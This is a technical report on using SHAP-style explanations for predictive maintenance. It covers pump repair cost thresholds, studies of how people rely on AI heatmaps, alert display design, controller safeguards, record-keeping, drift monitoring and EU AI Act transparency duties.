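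Models trained on rare failures are often badly calibrated, because training software can give failures extra weight so that the model doesn't miss them. Counting each failure 50 times would turn a true probability of 1% into a predicted 34%. Past repairs also distort the records, so the analyst should check calibration after every retraining and count badly worn parts as well as breakdowns.

### Checking before replacing a part

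Now suppose the pump does have a fault and the chart points to one part. Replacing the wrong part wastes 40,000, while a reliable inspection, one that always finds the faulty part, costs 2,000. Let $a$ be the plant's teardown agreement rate. Inspecting first is cheaper when

$$(1-a)\times40{,}000>2{,}000,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a<1-\frac{2{,}000}{40{,}000}=95\%$$

The plant that found 30 matches in 36 teardowns had an interval of 68% to 92%. All of it is below 95%, so mechanics there should inspect first. Replacing parts based on the chart alone would waste between 3,200 and 12,800 per repair on average. Even with no mismatches, the plant would need 73 teardowns to raise the lower end of the interval to 95% and justify skipping the inspection.

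The figure of 40,000 applies only if someone notices the mistake in time. If the pump goes back into service still faulty and then fails, the wrong repair costs 440,000, and inspecting first pays unless the agreement rate is above 99.5%.

Other complications favour skipping the inspection. If the inspection identifies the wrong part 10% of the time, the threshold falls from 95% to 85%. It also falls to 85% if waiting for an inspector raises the chance of failure by one percentage point, because that adds 4,000 to the cost of inspecting. In either case the threshold lies inside the interval from 68% to 92%, so 36 teardowns are too few to determine whether to skip the inspection.

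Repair costs also differ between parts. Tightening the casing mounts might cost 500, less than the inspection, so a mechanic whose chart points to the mounts can tighten them and measure the vibration again. A chart that points to the bearing calls for an inspection first. The agreement rate can also differ between parts, so the relevant rate is the one for charts that point to the part in question.

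Some inspections are dangerous, such as entering a tank or opening an energised cabinet, and some can damage the machine. If opening a clean bearing housing lets in enough dirt to cause a failure 1% of the time, the inspection costs 6,000 once that risk is included. A vibration measurement or an oil sample may provide the needed information without anyone having to open the machine.

A reliable inspection also lowers the fault probability at which an alert is worth a response. Inspecting every alerted pump and repairing only the faulty ones costs $2{,}000+p\times40{,}000$ on average, which is less than the cost of waiting when $p$ exceeds 2,000/360,000, or about 0.6%. The plant should therefore start inspecting well below the 10% at which a repair without an inspection pays for itself. At 0.6%, mechanics would carry out about 180 inspections for each fault they found, so in practice the size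 of the crew may set the threshold.

### Scania's table of error costs

Published maintenance data rarely include costs. One exception is a set of records from 33,641 Scania trucks, released for a 2024 prediction contest. The trucks fall into five classes, from 0 for healthy to 4 for a component about to fail. The organisers gave each mistake a cost that depends on its direction and on how many classes separate the prediction from the truth:

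| Size of the mistake | Cost if the truck is healthier than predicted | Cost if the truck is closer to failure than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One class | 7 | 200 |
| Two classes | 8 | 300 |
| Three classes | 9 | 400 |
| Four classes | 10 | 500 |

Flagging a healthy truck as about to fail costs 10, and missing one that is about to fail costs 500. If these were the only two classes, and $p$ were the probability that the truck is about to fail, flagging would have the lower expected cost when $500p>10(1-p)$, or when $p$ exceeds 10/510, about 2%. The pump rule has the same form. An unnecessary repair costs 40,000, and failing to repair a pump that needs it costs 360,000 more than repairing it, so the threshold is again 40,000/400,000, or 10%.

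In *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) trained an XGBoost model on these records. Its total misclassification cost on 5,045 test trucks was 37,733, compared with 39,123 for the best earlier result they list. The model classified only 14 of the 142 deteriorating trucks as healthy but flagged 3,147 of the 4,903 healthy ones, and those false alarms account for 82% of the total cost.

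Without a model, putting every truck in class 4 would cost 49,671, and putting every truck in class 0 would cost 56,100. The model's cost is 24% below the lower of these. One of the earlier contest models, by Carpentier and colleagues, also cost exactly 49,671, so it did no better than calling in every truck.

The model's advantage depends heavily on the cost of a false alarm. If each one cost 60% more than the table states, acting on the model's predictions would cost more than ignoring every truck. A fleet manager would need to know whether the table's figure of 10 covers the driver's lost day as well as the mechanic's time. Dimidov and colleagues acknowledge that so many false alarms make the policy close to routine preventive maintenance.

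They also explained the model with SHAP. The most influential input was the time step of the truck's latest reading, and low-to-medium values pushed predictions towards imminent failure. The training data used the last reading from each truck, so this input may partly reflect when a truck's record ended. That could help explain why the model flagged 16% of healthy trucks in the training data but 64% in the test data, although ordinary overfitting could also explain it. Either way, the explanation gives an engineer a reason to question the model, but it doesn't help a mechanic decide where to look, because a time step isn't something they can inspect.

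### What an explanation is worth

An explanation saves money if it makes repairs cheaper or prevents wrong ones. In *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance*, Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball (2025) ask when this saving justifies using a simpler, more interpretable model that predicts less accurately. Their basic condition is that precision, the share of the model's alerts that are correct, exceeds the cost of maintenance divided by the cost of failure. With the pump's costs, more than 10% of alerts must be correct.

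This condition applies to all the alerts together, so a system can meet it even if some repairs aren't worth making. Suppose a system flags 100 pumps with a 40% chance of failure and another 100 with a 4% chance. Its precision is 22%, which meets the condition. But repairing the second group costs 4 million and prevents failures that would cost only 1.6 million.

To compare models, Hughes and colleagues divide the money a model saves by the money a perfect predictor without explanations would save:

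$$\text{CER}=\frac{R-\alpha r(R+H)}{1-r}$$

Here $R$ is the share of failures the model catches, $H$ is the number of false alarms per actual failure, and $r$ is the cost of maintenance divided by the cost of failure. The factor $\alpha$ is the cost of maintenance with an explanation divided by its cost without one, so $\alpha=0.8$ means explanations make maintenance 20% cheaper.

When failures are very expensive, explanations can't make up for failures the model misses. With $r=0.1$, a black-box model that catches 95% of failures and raises no false alarms has a ratio of 0.95. An interpretable model that catches 80% would reach only 0.80/0.9 = 0.89, even if its explanations made all maintenance free. In a simulation of 300 components, Hughes and colleagues found that the interpretable model could never match the more accurate one when $r$ was below 0.22. When $r$ was 0.5, it could match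 it if explanations cut maintenance costs by 37%.

The weak point is $\alpha$, which Hughes and colleagues assume rather than measure. Their trade-off also doesn't arise when a plant adds SHAP to the model it already runs, because the predictions stay the same. The plant then only has to decide whether the charts save more than they cost to produce and read.

Teardown records allow a rough estimate of what the charts save. Suppose the charts point to the right part in 83% of faulty pumps, while a fixed label, "check the bearing", is right in 70%. If mechanics replaced parts without inspecting them, the charts would save about 13% of 40,000, or 5,300 per repair. If they checked the bearing and the mounts in turn, at 2,000 each, and stopped when they found the fault, the charts would save only about 270 by getting the order right more often. Cheap inspections therefore limit both the harm from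 a bad explanation and the value of a good one. The interval around the 83% figure includes 70%, so the true saving could be zero.

### Experiments with image highlights

These calculations assume the mechanic follows a rule, but people may trust a chart too much or too little. The largest experiments on this use images, where the explanation highlights the area that influenced the model.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* reports two experiments. In the first, 48 Siemens factory workers each checked 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All the workers saw the model's quality score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of suspected defects. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on good and defective boards, was 88.6% without heatmaps and 96.3% with them. Workers with heatmaps found 93.0% of the defects, compared with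 82.0% for those without. Both groups took about 5 seconds per picture.

Much of this gain came from workers trusting a good model. The model alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers without heatmaps made its results worse by overruling it, while those with heatmaps improved them slightly. Workers with heatmaps also rejected 96.9% of its wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those without. This is encouraging but rests on few errors, since the model's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 pictures.

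In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions both with and without them. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed more of the model's correct predictions (82.1% compared with 72.4%) and overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% compared with 57.7%). The paper reports no significance test for the last difference, but the result still doesn't support its general conclusion that explanations help experts catch a model's mistakes.

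Neither experiment varied whether the heatmap was right. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, did so with a simulated AI and pictures of chocolate moulds, each containing 81 bars. Participants had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. They always saw the AI's verdict, and in half of the experiment a red box also marked the supposed fault. The second of two experiments, each with 30 people from a university participant pool, gave these error rates:

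| What the simulated AI did | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Detected a fault and marked it | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Detected a fault but marked the wrong bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed a fault | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Reported a fault in a good mould | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Correctly reported no fault | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. Overall errors fell from 24.3% to 12.5%, because correct boxes were almost five times as common as misplaced ones. Eye tracking showed that when the box was misplaced, participants spent less time searching the rest of the mould (1.6 seconds instead of 2.6) and looked at the real fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%. When they saw no fault in the box, many wrongly concluded that the whole mould was fine.

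At these error rates, the boxes do more good than harm on correctly flagged moulds if more than about 45% of them are in the right place. Charts with an agreement rate of 68% to 92% would be well above that threshold. However, the threshold may be different for other systems. Müller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on cues that were usually right, so a rare mistake by a dependable system could be more likely to mislead people than a misplaced box was here.

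An explanation can also be accurate while the model is wrong, as with the pneumonia model and asthma. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians notice such errors. The study randomised 457 clinicians in 13 US states to see a model's predictions with or without image explanations. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases, test results and X-rays. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models.

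| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

These changes are relative to a baseline accuracy of 73.0% without AI. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. Even so, they recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the lost accuracy (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial can't rule out a useful benefit, but it gives no reason to rely on clinicians to detect a biased model from its heatmaps.

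Showing an explanation can also add little to the benefit of a prediction when the model works well. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The second increase wasn't statistically significant.

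### From images to charts

Attribution charts for sensor readings are harder to check immediately than highlighted images. A worker can look at the highlighted spot on a circuit board and see whether a component is missing, but a mechanic whose chart has a bar labeled "bearing vibration" can't see the bearing without opening the housing. Experiments with images therefore probably overstate how well people would catch mistakes in sensor charts.

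A short literature search found no trial that tested SHAP charts of machine sensor data on maintenance staff, although one may exist. The closest study it found was on insulin dosing. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) explained a dosing model with an extension of Shapley values that also gives credit to pairs of inputs. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, first unaided, then with the model's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. A panel of specialists supplied the reference doses.

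| Help given | Average error (insulin units) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Adding the explanation had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, but the clinicians' confidence clearly rose. The clinicians also all went through the conditions in the same order, seeing the same patients each time, at least a week apart, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

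He et al. secretly replaced the explanations with shuffled ones in ten cases. The benefit shrank, and for some clinicians it reversed. Junior clinicians were the most vulnerable. The study's measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't show how much worse the doses became.

To make the explanations acceptable, specialists wrote rules about which inputs should raise or lower the dose, and the software fitted the attributions to those rules. In one case this changed a contribution from negative to positive while the dosing model stayed the same. If the model had responded in the wrong direction, the adjusted chart would have hidden it. A similar rule applied to the pneumonia model's chart could have hidden its asthma effect. When an attribution contradicts expert knowledge, it is safer to test the model directly and correct it if necessary.

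### What to show with an alert

SHAP's standard charts suit developers better than mechanics. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) describes the outputs of SHAP and LIME as scores and plots for model developers and data scientists. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, most participants liked SHAP charts, but several couldn't interpret the axis or its units until someone explained them. Participants asked for lines marking normal values and a better view of changes over time. One clinician approved of a chart because its top input was the one they would have guessed, but that match is little evidence that the chart is right.

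For the pump, a display could contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Probability and period | About 12% chance of failure within 30 days, from 24 failures among 200 similar pumps |
| Contributions by group | Vibration 4 points, load 1 point |
| Comparison case | Average pump in the fleet |
| Readings | Each sensor plotted over the past month, with its normal range |
| Ties | Bearing and casing can't be separated: 14 of 25 retrained models rank the bearing first |
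| Track record | Charts pointed to the right part in 30 of 36 opened pumps (68% to 92%) |
| Next check | Test the casing mounts, then check the bearing's fault frequencies |

The display should show the tie beside the bars, since a reader who sees "bearing" at the top is unlikely to look for a warning elsewhere. It should also show the readings, because a group total can hide a disagreement between two sensors. The list of checks should state that finding one part in good order doesn't close the alert. Otherwise a mechanic may stop searching, like the participants who stopped after finding nothing in the red box.

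The points in the second row are log-odds, the unit SHAP often uses for a classifier's score, not percentages. One extra point raises a probability of 10% to 23%, but a probability of 1% only to 2.7%. The display should give the probability once, for the whole alert, and use the bars only to compare groups.

Decimal places are better left out because they suggest a precision that the values would not keep if the model were retrained. Small contributions can go into one bar labeled "other" that shows their total. Wording such as "caused by vibration" is also better left out, because it presents a claim about the model as a claim about the machine. If the largest contribution comes from something nobody can inspect, such as the Scania model's time step, the screen should show this so that the operator doesn't mistake the next bar for the main reason.

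Nguyen and colleagues, who tested attributions for turbofan engines, advise publishing the deletion curve next to the heatmap. The curve helps an engineer choose an attribution method, but a mechanic repairing a pump would learn more from the track record, because it covers faults found in real pumps.

This design is a reasoned proposal that still needs testing. A plant could test it on old alerts whose faults it already knows. Mechanics would work through the alerts with the chart, without it, and with some charts altered to point to the wrong part, then say what they would inspect. If they find far fewer faults with the altered charts, the display needs changing before it goes into service.

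### Controllers that act without a person

When a controller stops a machine by itself, nobody reads the explanation beforehand, so the explanation can't prevent a wrong action. It can do little more when someone has two seconds to approve a shutdown and no way to check whether it is needed. Protection against wrong actions has to come from rules that engineers set in advance.

Those rules start with the threshold for stopping the machine. If an unnecessary stop costs 5,000 and a failure costs 400,000, the cost rule stops the machine when the probability of failure exceeds 1.25%. But a controller that decides once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, and if only 0.1% of them are false stops, the machine stops needlessly more than once a day. Engineers therefore have to set the threshold based on the number of false stops per month as well as the cost of each. Requiring several high scores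 in a row helps less than it might seem, because a faulty sensor can give the same wrong reading for hours.

Other rules limit the harm the controller can do when it is wrong. An extruder controller might be allowed to lower the screw speed by no more than 5% a minute and never below a fixed minimum. If a reading is missing or impossible, the controller should ignore the model, move to a known safe setting and call an operator. Stopping can also be unsafe. An insulin pump that stays off too long endangers the patient, so it also needs a rule for resuming delivery. A pump that cools a reactor may need to keep running even with a worn bearing. Where a wrong action could cause serious harm, a separate protective device that doesn't use the model should be able to override the controller.

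Comparing the two vibration sensors directly is faster and more reliable than having the controller check its own attribution, for example by blocking a stop when one sensor supplies more than 70% of the score. The two sensors normally differ by less than about one standard deviation, so a much larger difference is a reason to distrust one of them. The result of the 70% rule would depend on a software setting. For the alerted pump, bearing vibration supplies 80% of model A's score under marginal Shapley values and 44% under conditional ones, so the rule would block the stop with the first setting and allow it with the second.

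Attributions are more useful after the system has acted, provided it has kept the inputs and settings needed to reproduce them. If the same temperature probe had the largest attribution in 40 of the past 50 unnecessary stops, an engineer would have good reason to test that probe and its wiring. A reviewer can also rerun the model with the suspect reading corrected to see whether the controller would still have stopped the machine.

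## What to record, monitor and disclose

A reviewer can't reproduce or judge an attribution bar chart from a saved picture alone. For the alerted pump, with readings of 2 for bearing vibration, 2 for casing vibration and 1 for load, model A's chart could show (4, 0, 1) or (2.2, 1.8, 1), depending on the value function. The picture doesn't show which value function produced the chart or whether anyone tested it.

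To recompute the chart, the reviewer needs the exact model file, the readings as the model received them, the value function, the background data and the input groups. They also need the software versions and settings, including those for the programs that filter the sensor signals before the model runs. To judge whether the chart was a good reason to act, they need the results of the retraining and deletion tests, the track record of earlier charts, and a record of what people did and found.

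### Two published checklists

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, but they do not present it as an agreed standard. Nguyen and colleagues, who tested attributions for turbofan engines, ask that any report an engineer will read beside a work order include the model's accuracy, a deletion curve and the seed agreement.

| Information | Sarpong and Commey | Nguyen and colleagues |
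|---|---|---|
| Model, training data and the output explained | Yes | No |
| Definition and grouping of inputs | Yes | No |
| Background data and value function | Yes | No |
| Sampling or path settings, and sampling error | Yes | No |
| Axioms the method satisfies | Yes | No |
| Predictive accuracy | No | Yes |
| Randomisation check | Yes | No |
| Faithfulness | Yes | Yes |
| Stability under input noise | Yes | No |
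| Agreement after retraining | No | Yes |
| Known failure modes | Yes | No |
| Physical findings, action and outcome | No | No |

The longer list is much better for reproducing a chart, but a chart that satisfies all ten items can still highlight a different part after the model is retrained. Sarpong and Commey ask for at least one measure of stability, and the measures they suggest test small changes to the inputs. In the turbofan tests, attributions that barely changed under input noise still changed considerably after retraining.

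Sarpong and Commey also show how short a report can be, using an example for TreeSHAP on a credit-risk model. The example report specifies the value function and the 1,000 reference cases, and includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71. It gives a faithfulness figure but no stability figure, although both are on the checklist.

To measure accuracy, Nguyen and colleagues want reports to include the typical error and a score that penalises late warnings more than early ones. A prediction of remaining life that is $k$ flight cycles too long adds $e^{k/10}-1$ to the score, while one that is $k$ cycles too short adds $e^{k/13}-1$. An error of 20 cycles therefore adds 6.4 if the prediction is too long and 3.7 if it is too short. On one set of engines, their LSTM and Transformer had similar typical errors, 15.5 and 16.1 cycles, but scores of 436 and 807. The Transformer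 must therefore have made more large errors or more late ones, which the typical error alone would not show. They want both figures reported for the published test engines so that readers can compare models, but a plant also needs them for its own machines.

Neither list includes what mechanics found after earlier alerts, what the plant did this time or how the machine performed afterwards. This omission is understandable in a checklist for research papers, but it is a serious gap in a document that accompanies a work order. Before a costly action, the record should also include the probability and costs used in the decision and the name of whoever made it.

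### A record for the pump alert

This specimen uses the pump example, with invented details about the plant and the repair:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | Pump 17, 1 September 2026, 09:40; score 5, threshold 4 |
| Readings | Bearing vibration 2, casing vibration 2, load 1; all quality labels good |
| Model | Model A, version 3; model file and signal-processing version saved |
| Probability | 12% chance of failure within 30 days (8% to 17%) |
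| Output explained | Raw score, not the probability |
| Value function and software | Marginal; mode set explicitly; library version saved |
| Background data | All fleet readings from January to June 2026; file saved |
| Groups | Vibration (bearing and casing sensors); load |
| Attributions | Bearing 4, casing 0, load 1; vibration group 4 |
| Retraining | Bearing ranks above casing in 14 of 25 models; vibration group gets 4 in all 25 |
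| Deletion | Score falls to 1 without the vibration readings and to 4 without load |
| Track record | Charts pointed to the right part in 30 of 36 opened pumps (68% to 92%) |
| Decision | Shift engineer ordered an inspection (2,000 euros) before any bearing replacement (40,000 euros) |
| Findings | Casing mounts tight; outer ring of bearing pitted |
| Action and result | Mechanics replaced the bearing; after 30 days, vibration and metal particles in the oil were normal |

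The analyst should complete and lock every entry up to and including the track record before anyone opens the pump. Otherwise a later version of the chart could replace the one people used.

For this teardown, Model A's chart ranked the bearing first, but 11 of the 25 retrained models ranked the casing first, so the evidence supported only the vibration group. If the plant counted any fault in that group as a match, the agreement rate would rise without the charts becoming more useful for choosing between parts. The plant should keep separate tallies for charts whose top-ranked part stays the same after retraining and charts that support only a group.

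A plant with hundreds of alerts can store the settings, background data and test results once, under a version number. The record for each alert then needs only its readings, attributions, decision and findings. Every few months, a colleague should try to rebuild some old charts from the records to check that nothing is missing.

### Monitoring after release

*DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026) combines four detectors to identify when a retailer's sales forecasts no longer fit current conditions. One tracks the size of the forecast errors, two check for unusual patterns and lasting shifts in those errors, and one compares the inputs with earlier data. The system signals a change when at least three detectors agree, then uses SHAP to look for the inputs responsible. It detected 97.8% of the artificial changes added to retail data, within 4.2 days.

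A plant couldn't use this voting rule unchanged, because three of the four detectors need actual outcomes. A shop soon learns its sales, but a plant may wait months for a failure, and repairs prevent many failures. Until outcomes arrive, only the input detector can vote, and one vote is never enough to raise a signal.

The input detector also misses changes in correlation, because it tests each input separately. Suppose the correlation between the pump's two vibration readings fell from 0.9 to 0.6 while each kept its mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. The tests would find no change. But the correlation between the scores of models A and B would fall from 0.92 to 0.68, so the two models would start to raise different alerts. Conditional values based on the old correlation would also be wrong. Model A's chart would still show (2.2, 1.8, 1) when the correct values were (2.8, 1.2, 1).

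The plant should therefore track the relations between sensors directly. For the two vibration readings, it can monitor their correlation and their difference. With 100 independent pairs of readings, an estimated correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval of about 0.85 to 0.93, so a fall to 0.6 would be obvious. Neighbouring readings from one pump aren't independent, so the plant would need to collect readings over a longer period for the same precision.

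Replacing a sensor can change a model's attributions. If a new bearing sensor reads half a standard deviation too high, model A's score and its attribution for bearing vibration both rise by 1, although the bearing has not changed. Technicians should log each sensor's serial number, position and calibration. Where possible, they should run the old and new sensors side by side before the model uses the new one.

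An analyst can monitor attributions by re-explaining a fixed set of past alerts after every software update. If their attributions change by more than sampling error while the model file stays the same, the software, its settings or the background data must have changed. If only new alerts get different attributions, the cause is more likely to be a change in the machines, sensors or operating conditions. This check doesn't replace tracking correlations, because a linear model's marginal values don't depend on them.

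The agreement rate changes slowly and comes from few teardowns. A plant could review its explanations whenever a block of ten teardowns has 5 or fewer matches. If the true rate is still 83%, this would happen in about 1.5% of blocks. If the rate has fallen to 50%, it would happen in 62% of blocks, so even a fall that large would go undetected in more than a third of blocks.

### How repairs change the correlations

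A successful repair policy can weaken the correlations that an explanation relied on. Suppose each vibration reading is the sum of bearing wear, with a variance of 0.9, and the sensor's own noise, with a variance of 0.1. The correlation between the readings is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. If the plant responds to alerts by replacing bearings earlier, the standard deviation of wear across the fleet might halve. Its variance would then fall to 0.225, and the correlation to 0.225/(0.225 + 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

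The sensors and the physics are the same as before. The correlation is lower because the pumps now differ less in wear, so noise makes up more of the variation. A loose mount or faulty sensor can also lower the correlation, but it has a different effect on the gap between the readings:

| Situation | Correlation | Standard deviation of each reading | Standard deviation of their difference |
|---|---|---|---|
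| Original fleet | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Earlier bearing replacement | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Sensors disagree more | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The new policy also makes the background data outdated. If earlier replacement lowers the fleet's average bearing vibration by 0.5, updating the background data raises model A's bar for bearing vibration on the same pump from 4 to 5. Both bars are correct, but they compare the pump with the fleet at different times.

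A policy can also create correlations. Suppose operators start reducing the load whenever bearing vibration rises, so that load and vibration have a correlation of −0.5. For a pump with both vibrations at 2 and its load cut to −1, model A's score is 3. The marginal values are 4 for the vibration group and −1 for load, while the conditional values are 3 and 0, because low load now tends to accompany high vibration. Before the policy, when load was independent of vibration, both versions would have given 4 and −1.

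### When to stop using explanations to choose repairs

The plant should decide in advance what would make it stop choosing repairs from the charts. Reasonable triggers are:

- A colleague can't rebuild recent charts from their records.
- Someone changes the model, signal processing or background data without repeating the retraining and deletion tests. Caraker and colleagues likewise advise repeating their stability test after any data refresh or change to the inputs or training settings.
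- Someone replaces or moves a sensor without comparing its readings with the old ones.
- The correlation or difference between related sensors leaves its agreed range.
- Five or fewer of ten teardowns match the charts.
- A repair chosen from a chart leaves a dangerous fault in a machine.

While the charts are suspended, the alerts can continue if the predictions are still reliable. Mechanics would follow a fixed inspection checklist instead. The plant can restore the charts once it has found the cause and repeated the tests on recent alerts.

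### What the EU AI Act requires

Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires feature attribution or names any explanation method. Article 13 refers to the human-oversight measures in Article 14.

These duties apply to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission, a system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, where point 2 covers critical infrastructure, or because it is part of a regulated product covered by Annex I. A model that scores pumps is therefore not automatically high-risk.

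The European Commission's *Article 13* (consolidated text as of 27 July 2026) requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use them) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, what could affect it, and any foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This covers an attribution chart if the system has one, but doesn't oblige the provider (the company that develops or sells the system) to add one.

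The instructions must also describe the Article 14 oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. Where relevant, the instructions must explain how to collect and interpret logs. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, suggests explainability techniques as one way to help meet Article 13, but this advice is not a legal requirement.

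Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain it if it has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the systems listed in Annex III, except those in point 2, critical infrastructure. It therefore doesn't cover a system that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device.

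An amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed many of the high-risk duties. The National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for Annex III systems, including critical infrastructure, to 2 December 2027. An unofficial copy of the amended law, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, gives that date for the part of the Act containing Articles 13 and 14, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists machinery as a special case, so machine makers should check the rules for their products before relying on the 2028 date.

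Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so it appears to apply from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. But the right it grants depends on classification rules that start only in December 2027, and Article 113 doesn't cover how that right would work before then. Operators in aviation, medicine and industrial control also need to check their own sectors' rules.

### Disclosing unstable rankings

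Caraker and colleagues argue that Article 13 already requires providers to disclose unstable attributions, because the instability is a known circumstance that may create risks. They present this as their own interpretation, which no regulatory authority has reviewed. They cite point (3)(b)(ii), which concerns accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the wording about risks to health and safety is in point (3)(b)(iii).

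Under point (iii), the argument is plausible for a system whose charts help mechanics choose repairs, since a wrong choice could return a dangerous machine to service. It is weaker if only developers see the charts. Correlation between inputs does not by itself justify disclosure, because Caraker and colleagues found that strongly correlated inputs can keep a stable order when one clearly matters more.

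Disclosure is sensible whether or not the law requires it. Caraker and colleagues offer a template that lists the correlated inputs and the estimated flip rate, and includes an instruction to treat the inputs as "interchangeable contributors". That phrase could mislead a mechanic, because a worn bearing and a loose casing mount need different repairs even if a model can use either sensor. A more useful notice for the pump would be: "Of 25 retrained models, 14 rank bearing vibration first and 11 rank casing vibration first. This chart can't show which part is faulty. Inspect the casing mounts and the bearing before replacing either."
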